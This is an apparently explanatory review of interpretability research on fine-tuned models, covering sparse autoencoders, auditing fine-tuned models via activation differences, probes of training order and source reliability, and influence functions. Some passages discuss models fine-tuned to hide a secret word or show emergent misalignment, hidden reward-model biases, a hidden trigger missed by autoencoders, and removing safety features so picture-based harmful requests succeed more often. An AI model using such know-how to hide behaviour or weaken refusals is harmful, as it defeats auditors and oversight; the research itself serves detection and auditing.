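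In early layers, the SAEs used many features and still reconstructed picture vectors poorly. All three measures settled at around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that pictures are fully mapped onto language features by that layer but misaligned with them earlier. Since Gemma's weights never changed, any language feature that a picture activated must have existed already. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar exploratory finding in LLaVA 1.5, another image-reading model. For most of the classes examined, pictures and text about the same kind of object shared some of their strongest features.

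Naghashyar and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaVA-MORE, which combines CLIP with Llama 3.1 8B and whose language part had also been trained on pictures. They started with an SAE for each layer of the original Llama and continued training these SAEs on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 pictures with questions. They varied which positions counted toward the SAE's loss, and trained another set of SAEs from random starting values.

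| Starting point | Positions trained on | Mean FVU | Worst layer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama dictionary | Text | 0.005 | 0.037 | 3.2 million |
| Llama dictionary | Picture | 0.037 | 0.123 | 28.4 million |
| Llama dictionary | All | 0.032 | 0.123 | 31.6 million |
| Random | All | 0.050 | 0.198 | 31.6 million |

The unexplained share of the variance was about seven times higher for pictures than for text, even though the pictures had nine times as much training data. The random start can be compared only with the third row, where the Llama dictionary cut the error by about a third. The 0.005 for text may make the fit look better than it is, because one position with extremely large values could dominate the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in other models.

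The features' directions also depended on the layer. SAEs trained on text positions stayed close to the original dictionary in every layer, while those trained on picture positions turned far from it in the early layers and much less in the later ones.

### Unreadable, or ahead of the text?

A poor fit in early layers could mean that the picture vectors do not yet contain anything like the meaning of words, or that they contain it in a form that an early-layer dictionary lacks. A dictionary for layer 2, for example, comes from text at layer 2, where the model has done little to combine words with their context.

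Krojer and colleagues tested this by comparing picture vectors with the activations that text produces at eight layers of each language model. They ran nearly 3 million short picture descriptions through the model and stored these activations. For each picture vector, they found the five stored activations with the highest cosine similarity and took the words at those positions as its description. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five words fitted the marked region or something else in the picture. Across 15 models, 68% of the vectors passed. The pass rate was 32% when they compared the vectors with input embeddings instead, and 24% when they converted the vectors into next-token predictions.

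In their nine models, most picture vectors were readable at nearly every layer, including the first. Picture vectors from early layers were closer to text vectors from middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, than to those from early layers, and they changed little across layers. This suggests that text vectors become more like picture vectors as they move through the model, rather than that the model gradually translates pictures into language. It would also explain why an SAE for early-layer text reconstructs picture vectors badly.

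The evidence has some weak points. One suitable word out of five is a lenient standard, and two of the larger public models reached only 33–35%. Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether the readable content affects the model's answers. Still, the comparison with middle-layer text helps show where the meaning comes from. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out that next-token predictions cannot show whether meaning was already in the projected vectors or the language model added it. Vectors that are readable at the model's input must get their content from the encoder and projector.

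### Selecting spatial features

To find out what training on pictures had changed in Llama, Naghashyar and colleagues looked for features that help with spatial questions, such as whether a cup is on top of a table. They used the dictionaries trained on text positions and narrowed down about a million features in three steps.

1. They kept features whose cosine with their original direction was in the lowest quarter and whose average squared value was above a small threshold when the model answered questions about pictures. About 5% remained.
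2. They compared how often each feature was active on general questions and on questions with words like "left" or "behind", and kept those that were clearly more active on the spatial ones.
3. They replaced the questions with neutral requests, such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image", and discarded features that were no longer active.

The second step uses an odds ratio. If a feature is active on 2% of tokens in general questions and 10% in spatial ones, the ratio is (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.02 ÷ 0.98), or about 5.4. Batra and colleagues, who continued this work in August 2026, required a ratio of at least 3 and a difference of at least 5 percentage points. For the Llama model, 711 features passed all the steps.

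The 5% does not measure how much of the model changed, because the rule selects from the quarter of features with the lowest cosines, however little those features turned. The same rule selected about 20% of the features in PaliGemma 2, where the cutoff was a cosine of 0.88. But when Batra and colleagues matched the two dictionaries directly, they classified fewer than 4% of PaliGemma's features as rotated or new, so most of the 20% had hardly turned. The ten spatial features they describe in most detail are more reliable, with an average cosine of 0.98 between two training runs.

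A larger problem is that the selection does not use the four-stage design, so both the data and the model differ between the two dictionaries. The original dictionary was trained on Llama running on general text, and the new one on LLaVA-MORE running on short questions about pictures. The questions alone may have turned some features. Retraining the dictionary on the original Llama with the same questions, but no pictures, would identify those features.

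### Switching the features off

Next, Naghashyar and colleagues removed one feature at a time while the model answered. At each text position they subtracted the part of the activation *y* that lies along the feature's direction *v*, which has length 1:

*y*′ = *y* − (*y* · *v*)*v*

They tested each feature on general yes-or-no questions and on statements about one spatial relation, taken from the examples that activated the feature most. As a control, they removed random features from the same layer.

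| Relation | Layer | Change on that relation | Change on general questions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 7 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Across from | 11 | −12.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Below | 9 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| At the right side of | 14 | −10.2 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Left of | 12 | −9.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Beside | 18 | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The effects look specific, but some test sets were small. "Across from" had only 94 examples, so a drop of 12.8 points means about 12 more wrong answers. The table shows the features with the largest drops, and those drops would probably be somewhat smaller on new examples.

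It is also unclear which control the Llama figures represent. Batra and colleagues list ten of these Llama features again, with the same control figures as in the earlier paper's full results, but describe the control differently, as the effect of removing the same feature on non-spatial statements, such as that someone wears something. The two descriptions cannot both be right. The control is clearer in a separate test on PaliGemma 2, where removing ten randomly chosen features lowered spatial accuracy by only 0.5 points on average.

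### The heads that bring in the picture

A feature at a text position can depend on the picture only if attention has moved information from the picture to that position. Naghashyar and colleagues scored the attention heads with the gradient approximation to activation patching. They measured how strongly the text activations pointed along a feature's direction, first with the real picture and then with every picture vector replaced by an average over many pictures.

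They calculated the slopes for this approximation once with the real picture and once with the averaged one. Both generally identified a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers. Head 1 in layer 13 scored highly for features in layers 15 and 20, and on questions about which object was on top of another, it attended to the relevant objects, while the lowest-scoring heads did not. For the "above" feature in layer 7, the top head was in layer 5.

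These scores identify heads that carry information about the picture, but not necessarily about positions. The averaged vectors remove the objects and colours along with the layout, so a head that only encodes whether a cat is present could also score well. The scores also omit the sign of each head's effect, at least in the version that Batra and colleagues describe in detail, so a high-scoring head might weaken the feature instead of strengthening it.

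### From finding features to controlling them

Batra and colleagues extended the method to PaliGemma 2 and to InternVL3.5-2B, which contains a Qwen language model. Removing the top spatial features lowered accuracy on the matching relations by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL. General accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points.

They also tested whether comparing the models before and after training was necessary, by choosing features in PaliGemma 2 under different rules.

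| Selection rule | Spatial accuracy | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Also active under neutral requests | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions, rotated, and active with pictures | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All criteria | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the rotation criterion, removing the chosen features damaged general answers more than spatial ones. This is good evidence that the comparison helps find specific features. An SAE trained from scratch on LLaVA-MORE did no better, because its top ten candidates were active on every test example and removing them had almost no effect.

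The researchers used the same procedure to find features for reading text in pictures. Removing each of the top five lowered accuracy on the matching reading task by an average of 16.9 points. They also searched for features using harmful requests whose intent becomes clear only from the picture. For six categories of harm, removing the top feature lowered the success rate of such requests by 18 to 28 percentage points. In a minority of cases, removing a candidate feature made the output collapse instead of producing a refusal, and the researchers had to filter these cases out.

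The features contributed less to steering than the removal results might suggest. Adding a single spatial feature's direction raised PaliGemma's spatial accuracy by 2.6 points on average. The standard method, which adds at one layer the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect descriptions, raised it by 9.0 points. Applying that method at several layers increased the gain to 10.8 points, and also adding the feature's direction increased it to 12.6.

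To find out when the spatial features became important, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2 that had not yet had instruction tuning. The average drop was 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the later version. They conclude that training on pictures introduced most of these abilities. But the earlier version had already trained on pictures, so this comparison cannot distinguish what the model learned from pictures from what Gemma had already learned from text. The researchers had also picked the features for their effect in the later version. One feature, for "ahead of", mattered equally in both versions.

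### How much do these features depend on the picture?

The selection rule requires features to be active when a picture is present, but it measures their activity at text positions, so a feature that responds only to the word "above" in the question would qualify. Batra and colleagues therefore kept each question the same and changed the picture. When a plain grey image replaced the original, average activity fell by 36.8% for the text-reading features, 21.8% for the safety features and 8.3% for the spatial features. They conclude that all three groups depend on the content of the picture.

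The spatial features depend only weakly on the image, since over 90% of their activity remained without any visual content. They may mainly represent which relation the question asks about. If so, removing one would still impair answers to questions about that relation and leave other answers intact, even if the information about the layout were stored elsewhere. The neutral requests do not rule this out, because a feature passes if it is slightly active on just one of the five, and the spatial set includes requests to explain the objects' relative positioning.

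### What the text positions leave out

The main objection to this work is that both teams searched for features, and removed them, only at text positions. They chose those positions because the dictionary stays stable there. But picture positions make up about 90% of the tokens, and the dictionary changes most there. If the model combines an object with its location at picture positions, the analysis can miss it.

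Batra and colleagues reply that they want to know which of the language model's own features training has repurposed, not which features best reconstruct a picture. Activations at text positions receive information about the picture through attention but stay close to the original dictionary, so a feature's number keeps its meaning. Training the dictionary on picture positions shifts it toward the projector's output and weakens the link between a feature's number and its original meaning.

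This is a sound reason for comparing features at text positions, but it limits the conclusions to information that reaches those positions. A model could do much of its spatial reasoning among the picture vectors and pass on only the result. Krojer and colleagues found readable words at the picture positions, so the vectors there probably contain something worth studying. Their method needs no stable dictionary, but it identifies what a picture vector resembles rather than what training changed.

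## Can the source of the new data be read from the trained model?

Once training has turned new text into changes in a language model's weights, the text has no known position in the model. A picture given as input does, so researchers can tell which activations came from it. Asking where the weight changes came from may mean asking what the new data were about, whether the model keeps information from different sources separate, or which documents led to a particular answer.

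| Question | What the investigator needs | What a success provides |
|---|---|---|
| What were the new data about? | The model before and after training | A subject, such as baking |
| Does the model keep its sources apart? | Known examples from each source | A classifier that works on further examples |
| Which documents led to this answer? | The model and the training documents | A ranked list of documents |

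Only the subject can be inferred without any of the training data.

### Reading the subject from unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the new data. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use these changes to infer the subject of the new data. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has three steps.

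1. Run 10,000 ordinary texts through the model before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, subtract the old activation from the new one at each of the first five tokens, and average over the texts. This gives one vector for each position *j*: δⱼ = average of [*a*ⱼ(trained) − *a*ⱼ(base)].
2. Decode each vector into words. One way, the logit lens, treats the vector as if it came from the last layer and finds the tokens that would get the highest scores. Another, Patchscope, inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt that repeats one word after another, so that the model "repeats" the word closest to the vector.
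3. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding the vector at every position while it answers 20 everyday requests, at the highest strength that leaves the text coherent.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the models need to process only the first five tokens of each text, because each token can attend only to earlier ones.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced "stocks", "investments" and "options". Another model had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee". Across the models, a separate language model judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best position to be related to the fine-tuning data.

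The logit lens assumes that a direction in a middle layer means the same as it would in the final layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries a variant without this assumption. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates how a shift at that layer changes the final activation, then decodes the result into words that describe the shift's effect on the output.

To test whether the clues identify the data, Minder and colleagues gave them to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. They tested the investigator on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and the last was the cat model. A second language model, given the true aim of the fine-tuning, graded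 the investigator's description from 1 to 5.

| What the investigator had | Broad aim found (grade 2 or more) | Details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences made the investigator more than twice as successful at finding the broad aim and, according to Minder and colleagues, over 30 times as successful at finding the details. The second factor is imprecise, because the 1% presumably comes from very few successes across repeated runs (one model out of 33 would already be 3%). The 30% is more informative, since it means that for most models even the better investigator found the subject but not the specific claims. A grade of 2 is also lenient, because for a false-fact model it requires only the general topic, such as advice on baking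 cakes.

The result did not depend much on which language model was used as the investigator or the grader. Chat alone worked well on the models with a secret word, because their replies openly mention that they are playing a game. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) converts the activation differences of these secret-word models into sentences, and reports that the sentences include the secret word for most of them.

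### Why narrow training leaves a trace

If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making words about baking a little more likely everywhere. It can do this without using the context, so the change also appears on unrelated text. Wang, Engels and colleagues found something similar with LoRA, where one constant vector reproduced much of the effect of fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation with an ablation. At every token, they replaced the part of the trained model's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the base model:

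*a*′ = *Pa*(base) + (*I* − *P*)*a*(trained), with *P* = δδᵀ ÷ ‖δ‖²

The matrix *P* keeps only the part of an activation along δ. Suppose δ points along the first axis, the trained model's activation is (3, 2), and the base model's is (1, 1). The edited activation is then (1, 2).

The edit raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, so the direction had been helping the models predict those documents. On ordinary text, the edit lowered the loss in Qwen and Llama, as one would expect if the models had overfitted. In Gemma, it raised the loss slightly, but by about as much as control edits that used the difference between the base model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens. The control edits had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama, so the results there did not come simply from replacing activations.

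Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data largely removes the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With 80,000, steered text was hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than the model's usual replies were, although a few relevant tokens remained in Qwen.

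The added texts also made the models learn the false facts less well. In Llama, only 4,000 of them were enough to remove the trace, but belief in the false fact weakened as well. Belief weakened much less in Qwen and Gemma, so a model can apparently learn a fact without a trace of the fact's subject appearing on every text.

### Why broad training is harder to read

The method finds the change that all texts share, and broad training may produce little of it. Suppose that training on one subject shifts every activation by 1 in that subject's direction. If the data cover 100 subjects equally, and their directions are at right angles to one another, the average shift has a length of 0.1, with 0.01 along each direction. The change for a subject may still be large on texts about that subject, but the openings of random web pages will rarely show it.

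Experiments support this concern. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training. Adapting vision-language models to one field, which is less narrow training, left weaker but partly readable traces. They also compared fine-tuned chat models with their original base models, so that the difference included all of the chat training too. The investigator did about as well as before, so narrow fine-tuning on one false fact had evidently left a stronger constant trace than the much broader chat training before it.

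Success on narrowly fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence of how well an auditor would do with an ordinary one. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the models' next-token scores instead of their activations, reports that realistic audits can be hard. In auditing games based on 52 hidden biases of a reward model, which scores replies for use in training, some teams failed even after tens of researcher-hours.

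Broad training can also leave other readable traces, such as the date of its data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates which year a model treats as the present from how it matches years with verb tenses. Across 13 models, the estimate differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The estimate also shifted between stages of pre-training in OLMo 2 as the data changed. Dates and tenses occur in text on every subject, which may be why this signal survives in varied data. The signal gives a rough date for the data but doesn't identify its subject or publisher.

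### Early and late information inside the model

A model might also represent when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets in turn, with five passes over each. The datasets held questions and answers about different groups of famous people, 16,000 in all. Each person had a random alias, so the model could not use what it already knew about them. The researchers then asked the model questions that were not in the training data, such as what an alias means, and recorded its activations.

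When the average activations for each of the six groups were projected onto a suitable plane, they lay roughly on a straight line, in exactly the order of training. The lines from four separate training runs, with different aliases and test questions, were almost parallel. This suggests that the direction already existed in the pretrained model, since there is no obvious reason why separate runs would create the same one.

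Averages can line up even when individual cases overlap too much to tell apart. The researchers therefore trained a probe on 80% of the people in two groups and tested it on the rest. It distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjacent groups were harder to separate, especially early ones. The result also held for Qwen models, and a probe reached about 85% accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with LoRA.

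It is less clear what the probe detects. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger tested several possibilities by changing the training.

| Further experiment | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Train again on one old group | The group moves to the "most recent" end | The direction does not record the first exposure |
| Train one group for 15 passes instead of 5 | The group moves further toward that end | The amount of training matters too |
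| Train on all groups mixed together for 30 more passes | Accuracy falls to about 60–63% | Some of the old order remains without a difference in recency |
| Mix all groups from the start | Accuracy is 50% | The groups don't differ without a training order |

Groups the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent group. The six groups also fell in order along the direction that separates seen from unseen people. The probe may therefore measure something like familiarity, which rises with training and fades as the model learns other things.

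The researchers tested simpler versions of this explanation in a model trained in two stages. Recently learned aliases might just produce larger activations or more confident answers. The researchers calculated six statistics for each activation, including its length and its largest value. They sorted the examples into bins by all six statistics together, then discarded examples until each bin had equal numbers from both stages. At all but a few token positions, a new probe trained on this balanced set did about as well as one trained on a random set of the same size. Balancing seven statistics of the model's output scores, including measures of confidence, also made little difference except at the same few positions.

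They also sampled 20 continuations from each position to measure confidence over longer stretches of text. When they controlled for this measure, accuracy fell by several percentage points at most positions. So no single measure of confidence explains the signal, although a more complex trace of how well the model learned each alias still could. The researchers leave open whether both the order and the difference between seen and unseen people reflect some notion of confidence.

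The model can also learn to report the order. After further fine-tuning on questions about which of two stages an alias came from, it answered correctly for 79.8% of aliases not used in that fine-tuning. This shows that the model can use the information, but not that it does so without being trained to.

The signal can distinguish two publishers only if the model trained on their texts at different times, because there is no order to detect when the texts are thoroughly mixed. It is also tied more to the people in the texts than to individual documents. When every person appeared in both training stages but with different questions, a probe could identify the stage of a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and this weak signal disappeared after mixed training.

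### Does a model learn more from a reliable source?

A source can also affect how much a model learns from a text. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages, with two random strings as source tags.

In the first stage, the model saw statements that an alias stands for a famous person, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement had one of two tags. Statements with one tag agreed with the answers, while those with the other always disagreed. For instance, a statement that agreed said that an alias stands for Cleopatra, and the answers said that the person with this alias was a queen. In the second stage, the model saw only new statements about new aliases, with the same two tags. Nothing in this stage indicated which statements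 were reliable.

The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of statement, so the difference did not arise from a failure to learn the unreliable statements as text. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second.

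They then made the tags less accurate. When only half the statements with the reliable tag were true, the model ignored the tags. When 95% were true, the model relied more on false statements with the reliable tag than on true statements with the unreliable tag.

The researchers also included a third tag that the model had not seen in the first stage. When they asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one, so in this test it may have learned to discount the unreliable source rather than to favour the reliable one. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unknown one.

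The likely mechanism is alignment between gradients. Learning a statement helps with a question if both require similar weight changes. After the first stage, gradients for statements with the reliable tag had a higher cosine similarity with gradients for the matching questions, even before the model had trained on those statements. Larger batches weakened the effect, as one would expect if the randomness of small batches helps to align gradients. But larger batches also made the model worse at the whole task, so the cause remains uncertain.

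The model might instead store the source with each fact and check it before answering. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a stored source by probing the model's activations on questions about an alias. With the standard word order (tag, alias, person), simple probes could not identify which tag the statement had carried, even though the tag had changed what the model learned. The probes succeeded only when the alias came before the tag, probably because the model had then learned to predict the tag from the alias.

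This is almost the reverse of the training-order experiment, where the information was readable but had no known use. Probing for a source is therefore not enough to find out whether it affected a model. Both experiments used artificial aliases, and neither tested whether the effects occur with ordinary documents, which signal their reliability in much less regular ways.

### Influence functions

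Tracing an answer to documents usually begins with a counterfactual question: how would the answer change if one document had been missing from the training data? Retraining the model once for each document would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the change from the finished model. In the notation of Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, slightly changed, the influence of training document *z* on a query *q*, meaning a prompt with its answer, is

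*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

∇*L*(*z*) and ∇*L*(*q*) are the gradients of the loss on the document and on the query, with one slope for each weight. The Hessian, *H*, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction around the final weights. The product *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) gives the direction in which the weights would move if the document were missing, and multiplying by ∇*L*(*q*) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the query. A positive score, divided by the number of documents, estimates how much that loss would rise.

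A simple example is a model with a single weight, fitted to 100 numbers by minimising half the squared error. If the numbers average 5, the weight ends at 5 and the curvature is 1. Suppose one of the numbers is 9 and the query has the target 8. The slope of the loss is 5 − 9 = −4 for the 9 and 5 − 8 = −3 for the query. Their product divided by the curvature gives an influence of 12, so removing the 9 should raise the query's loss by about 12/100 = 0.12. Removing it and refitting moves the weight to 4.96 and raises the loss from 4.50 to 4.62, as predicted. With the same slopes and a curvature of 4, the weight would move only a quarter as far, because the loss on the remaining numbers would rise more steeply as it moved.

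The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that this is usually false for neural networks. The usual corrections make the formula computable but change what it estimates. Even the exact effect of leaving out one document is unstable, because two training runs on the same data differ by chance. Leaving out one document at a time also misses the effect of groups. If 50 documents state where Mara Velk comes from, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all 50 would keep the model from learning the fact.

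The size of *H* is a further obstacle, since a model with a billion weights gives it a billion rows and a billion columns. The simplest approximation ignores curvature and compares only gradients. TrackStar compresses the gradients of many examples and estimates curvature from them, while K-FAC approximates it layer by layer with smaller matrices. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from the output instead. They train the model briefly toward and away from it, then look for the training examples whose loss changes most.

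### How well facts can be traced

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced the tracing method TrackStar and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and its full training set of 160 billion tokens. They also searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those that state a given fact, on average 2.5 per fact. This was much harder than earlier tests, which had 300 distractors per query. The score was 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, averaged over the facts. TRAK, an older method, fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors to 0.001 with the full set of sentences.

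TrackStar did better, but BM25, a much simpler method, found more sentences that contained the fact. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight, and it doesn't use the model at all. TrackStar was better than BM25 at finding texts that affected the model. To measure this, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one step on each text found and recorded the change in the answer's probability. This test favours methods based on gradients, because a single training step is a gradient calculation. It also measures a text's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during the original training.

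Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented functions and sorting rules. These facts exist nowhere else, so the model can only have learned them from the documents that state them, which gives a clear right answer for scoring attribution methods. If *N* documents state a fact, a method's score is the share of them that it ranks among its top *N*.

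Most influence methods did poorly. With one document for each invented function, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, found 70%. With 50 documents per function, TRAK found under 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the query reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, a word-search method, did well throughout, but the unusual function names and rule words made the task easy for it.

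Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two features of the usual calculation. First, it averages over every token in a document, although only a few tokens state the fact. Second, the standard loss gives little weight to exactly those tokens once the model has learned them. If the model assigns probability *p* to the right token, then

gradient of −log *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]

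When *p* is 0.99, the standard gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient. As the model learns a fact better, the documents it learned from stand out less. Yu and colleagues therefore switched to log-odds and counted only the tokens with the highest scores.

In one test with distractors, simple gradient comparison found 1% of the right documents. Using only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds to 35%, and using both to 100%. Averaged over all tests, using both improved six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

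They also tested the log-odds correction on an existing set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. A larger drop in accuracy means the method found documents that mattered more.

| Method | Drop with the standard loss | Drop with log-odds and, where possible, top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| Simple gradient comparison | 7% | 23% |

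These results are for the largest number of documents removed, where nearly all of the gain came from log-odds and choosing the top tokens changed little. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports a similar kind of success with planted errors, such as Canada in place of Italy. Removing the ten examples that attribution methods ranked highest for each entity reduced false answers more than removing those chosen by simpler methods. The invented facts and planted errors came from fine-tuning on limited datasets, so these results do not show that anyone can trace a fact as reliably through a large model's whole training set.

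### Why an influential document may not contain the fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on two GPT-2 models trained from scratch. They trained the first on Wikipedia and the second on Wikipedia without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. For the second model, they also removed most sentences that mention only one of the two, unless that name was very common. They then checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences for the 261 facts that only the first model had learned.

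At best, 26% of the sentences in the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact. In a parallel test on grammar, up to 86% showed the right construction. When K-FAC was used to find the top ten, 66% mentioned only one part. Some were fragments with a place and a date, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", probably because the calculation gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

Part of this is error, but some of these sentences may have affected the answer. A model can choose "France" because the word occurs often, because the question asks for a country, or because names like the one in the question usually go with France. Texts that strengthen any of these tendencies make the right answer more probable without stating the fact. Chang and colleagues found many such texts among the most influential ones. They also found that influential texts stated the fact more often as model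 size and the amount of training data increased, perhaps because larger models rely less on these tendencies.

A text can state a fact and still have almost no influence on the model's answer. If the model already knew the fact, training on the text would have changed the weights very little. If many texts repeat the fact, removing any one of them would barely affect the answer. A word search may be the best way to find texts that contain the fact. Those texts can provide evidence that the answer is true, but finding out why the model gave it requires measuring influence.

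Retraining experiments confirm that the two sets of texts differ. The full model knew about 660 (20.5%) of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia. A fact counted as known only if the model made the right choice under three different wordings. The second model, trained without the supporting sentences, still knew about 400 of those 660. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited the documents that matched a fact and repeated part of a model's pre-training. They too conclude that current ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain what a model knows.

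*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found the same problem in continued training on Persian text. A model trained without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact still scored 30.1% on hard questions chosen to exclude knowledge carried over from English. Removing every sentence about the person or thing the fact described lowered the score to 24.4%, about the same as the English model's 24.1%. Removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference. Sentences that mentioned only one part of a fact had therefore helped the model answer correctly.

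Because the methods can disagree, a claim about one document's influence needs to be tested by retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the real effect of changing the data. Such tests take a lot of compute. The ones for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Without retraining, the choice of method can decide the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make, such as that a model did or did not depend on a particular source.

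## What is left unexplained, and what does that mean for transparency?

Every method described so far explains only part of what continued training changes in a model. The unexplained remainder comes in several kinds.

| What is unexplained | Example | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Activation variance that an SAE misses | 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction in Qwen-2.5-7B | Rare, weak or nonlinear patterns |
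| Performance outside a circuit | Up to 30% for the circuits that recall invented biographies | Backup pathways |
| Features nobody can interpret | Most of the model-specific features in Claude 3 Sonnet | Behaviour that the strongest example passages don't reveal |
| Drift with no known function | OLMo-1B's middle layer kept changing after its accuracy had levelled off | Effects on behaviour that nobody tested |
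| Differences between dictionaries | Two SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different features | Whether a feature comes from the model or from the SAE |

### What an SAE leaves out

An SAE's error is the activation minus its reconstruction. This error might be random noise, or it might consist of features that a larger dictionary would pick up. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, made the first close analysis of it, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a matrix *B* that predicts the error from the activation *x*, which divides the activation into three parts:

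*x* = *x̂* + *Bx* + *r*

Here *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction, *Bx* is the linear error and *r* is the nonlinear error. Depending on the SAE, the linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance. A similar linear prediction accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. A feature missing from the SAE would make the error predictable in this way, because the feature's contribution is still present in the activation, but random noise would not.

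The nonlinear part is harder to explain. In the middle layers, as the dictionaries grew, the linear part shrank but the nonlinear part stayed about the same size, provided the number of active features didn't change. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries will never remove the nonlinear part. In some other layers, it shrank a little.

Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features. A better search for the feature values reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

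Large SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones, so a researcher who finds nothing with a small SAE gains less than they might hope by repeating the search with a larger one.

As in Qwen-2.5-7B, one dominant direction can hide much of the error from the usual score. If that direction holds a share *w* of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, Delisle and Tan show that

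FVU outside the dominant direction ≈ total FVU ÷ (1 − *w*)

In GPT-2, *w* is 0.97, so an SAE that leaves 0.4% of the total variance unexplained leaves about 13% of the rest unexplained. The correction is much smaller for some public dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope 2, where it only about doubles the error.

### How a small error can change behaviour

FVU averages the error over all tokens and gives every direction equal weight, so an SAE can miss the signal that starts a behaviour with almost no effect on its FVU. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100, and a hidden trigger adds a vector of length 10 on one token in 10,000. An SAE without a feature for the trigger makes a squared error of 100 on that token, which adds only 0.01 to the average squared error, or 0.01 percentage points to the FVU.

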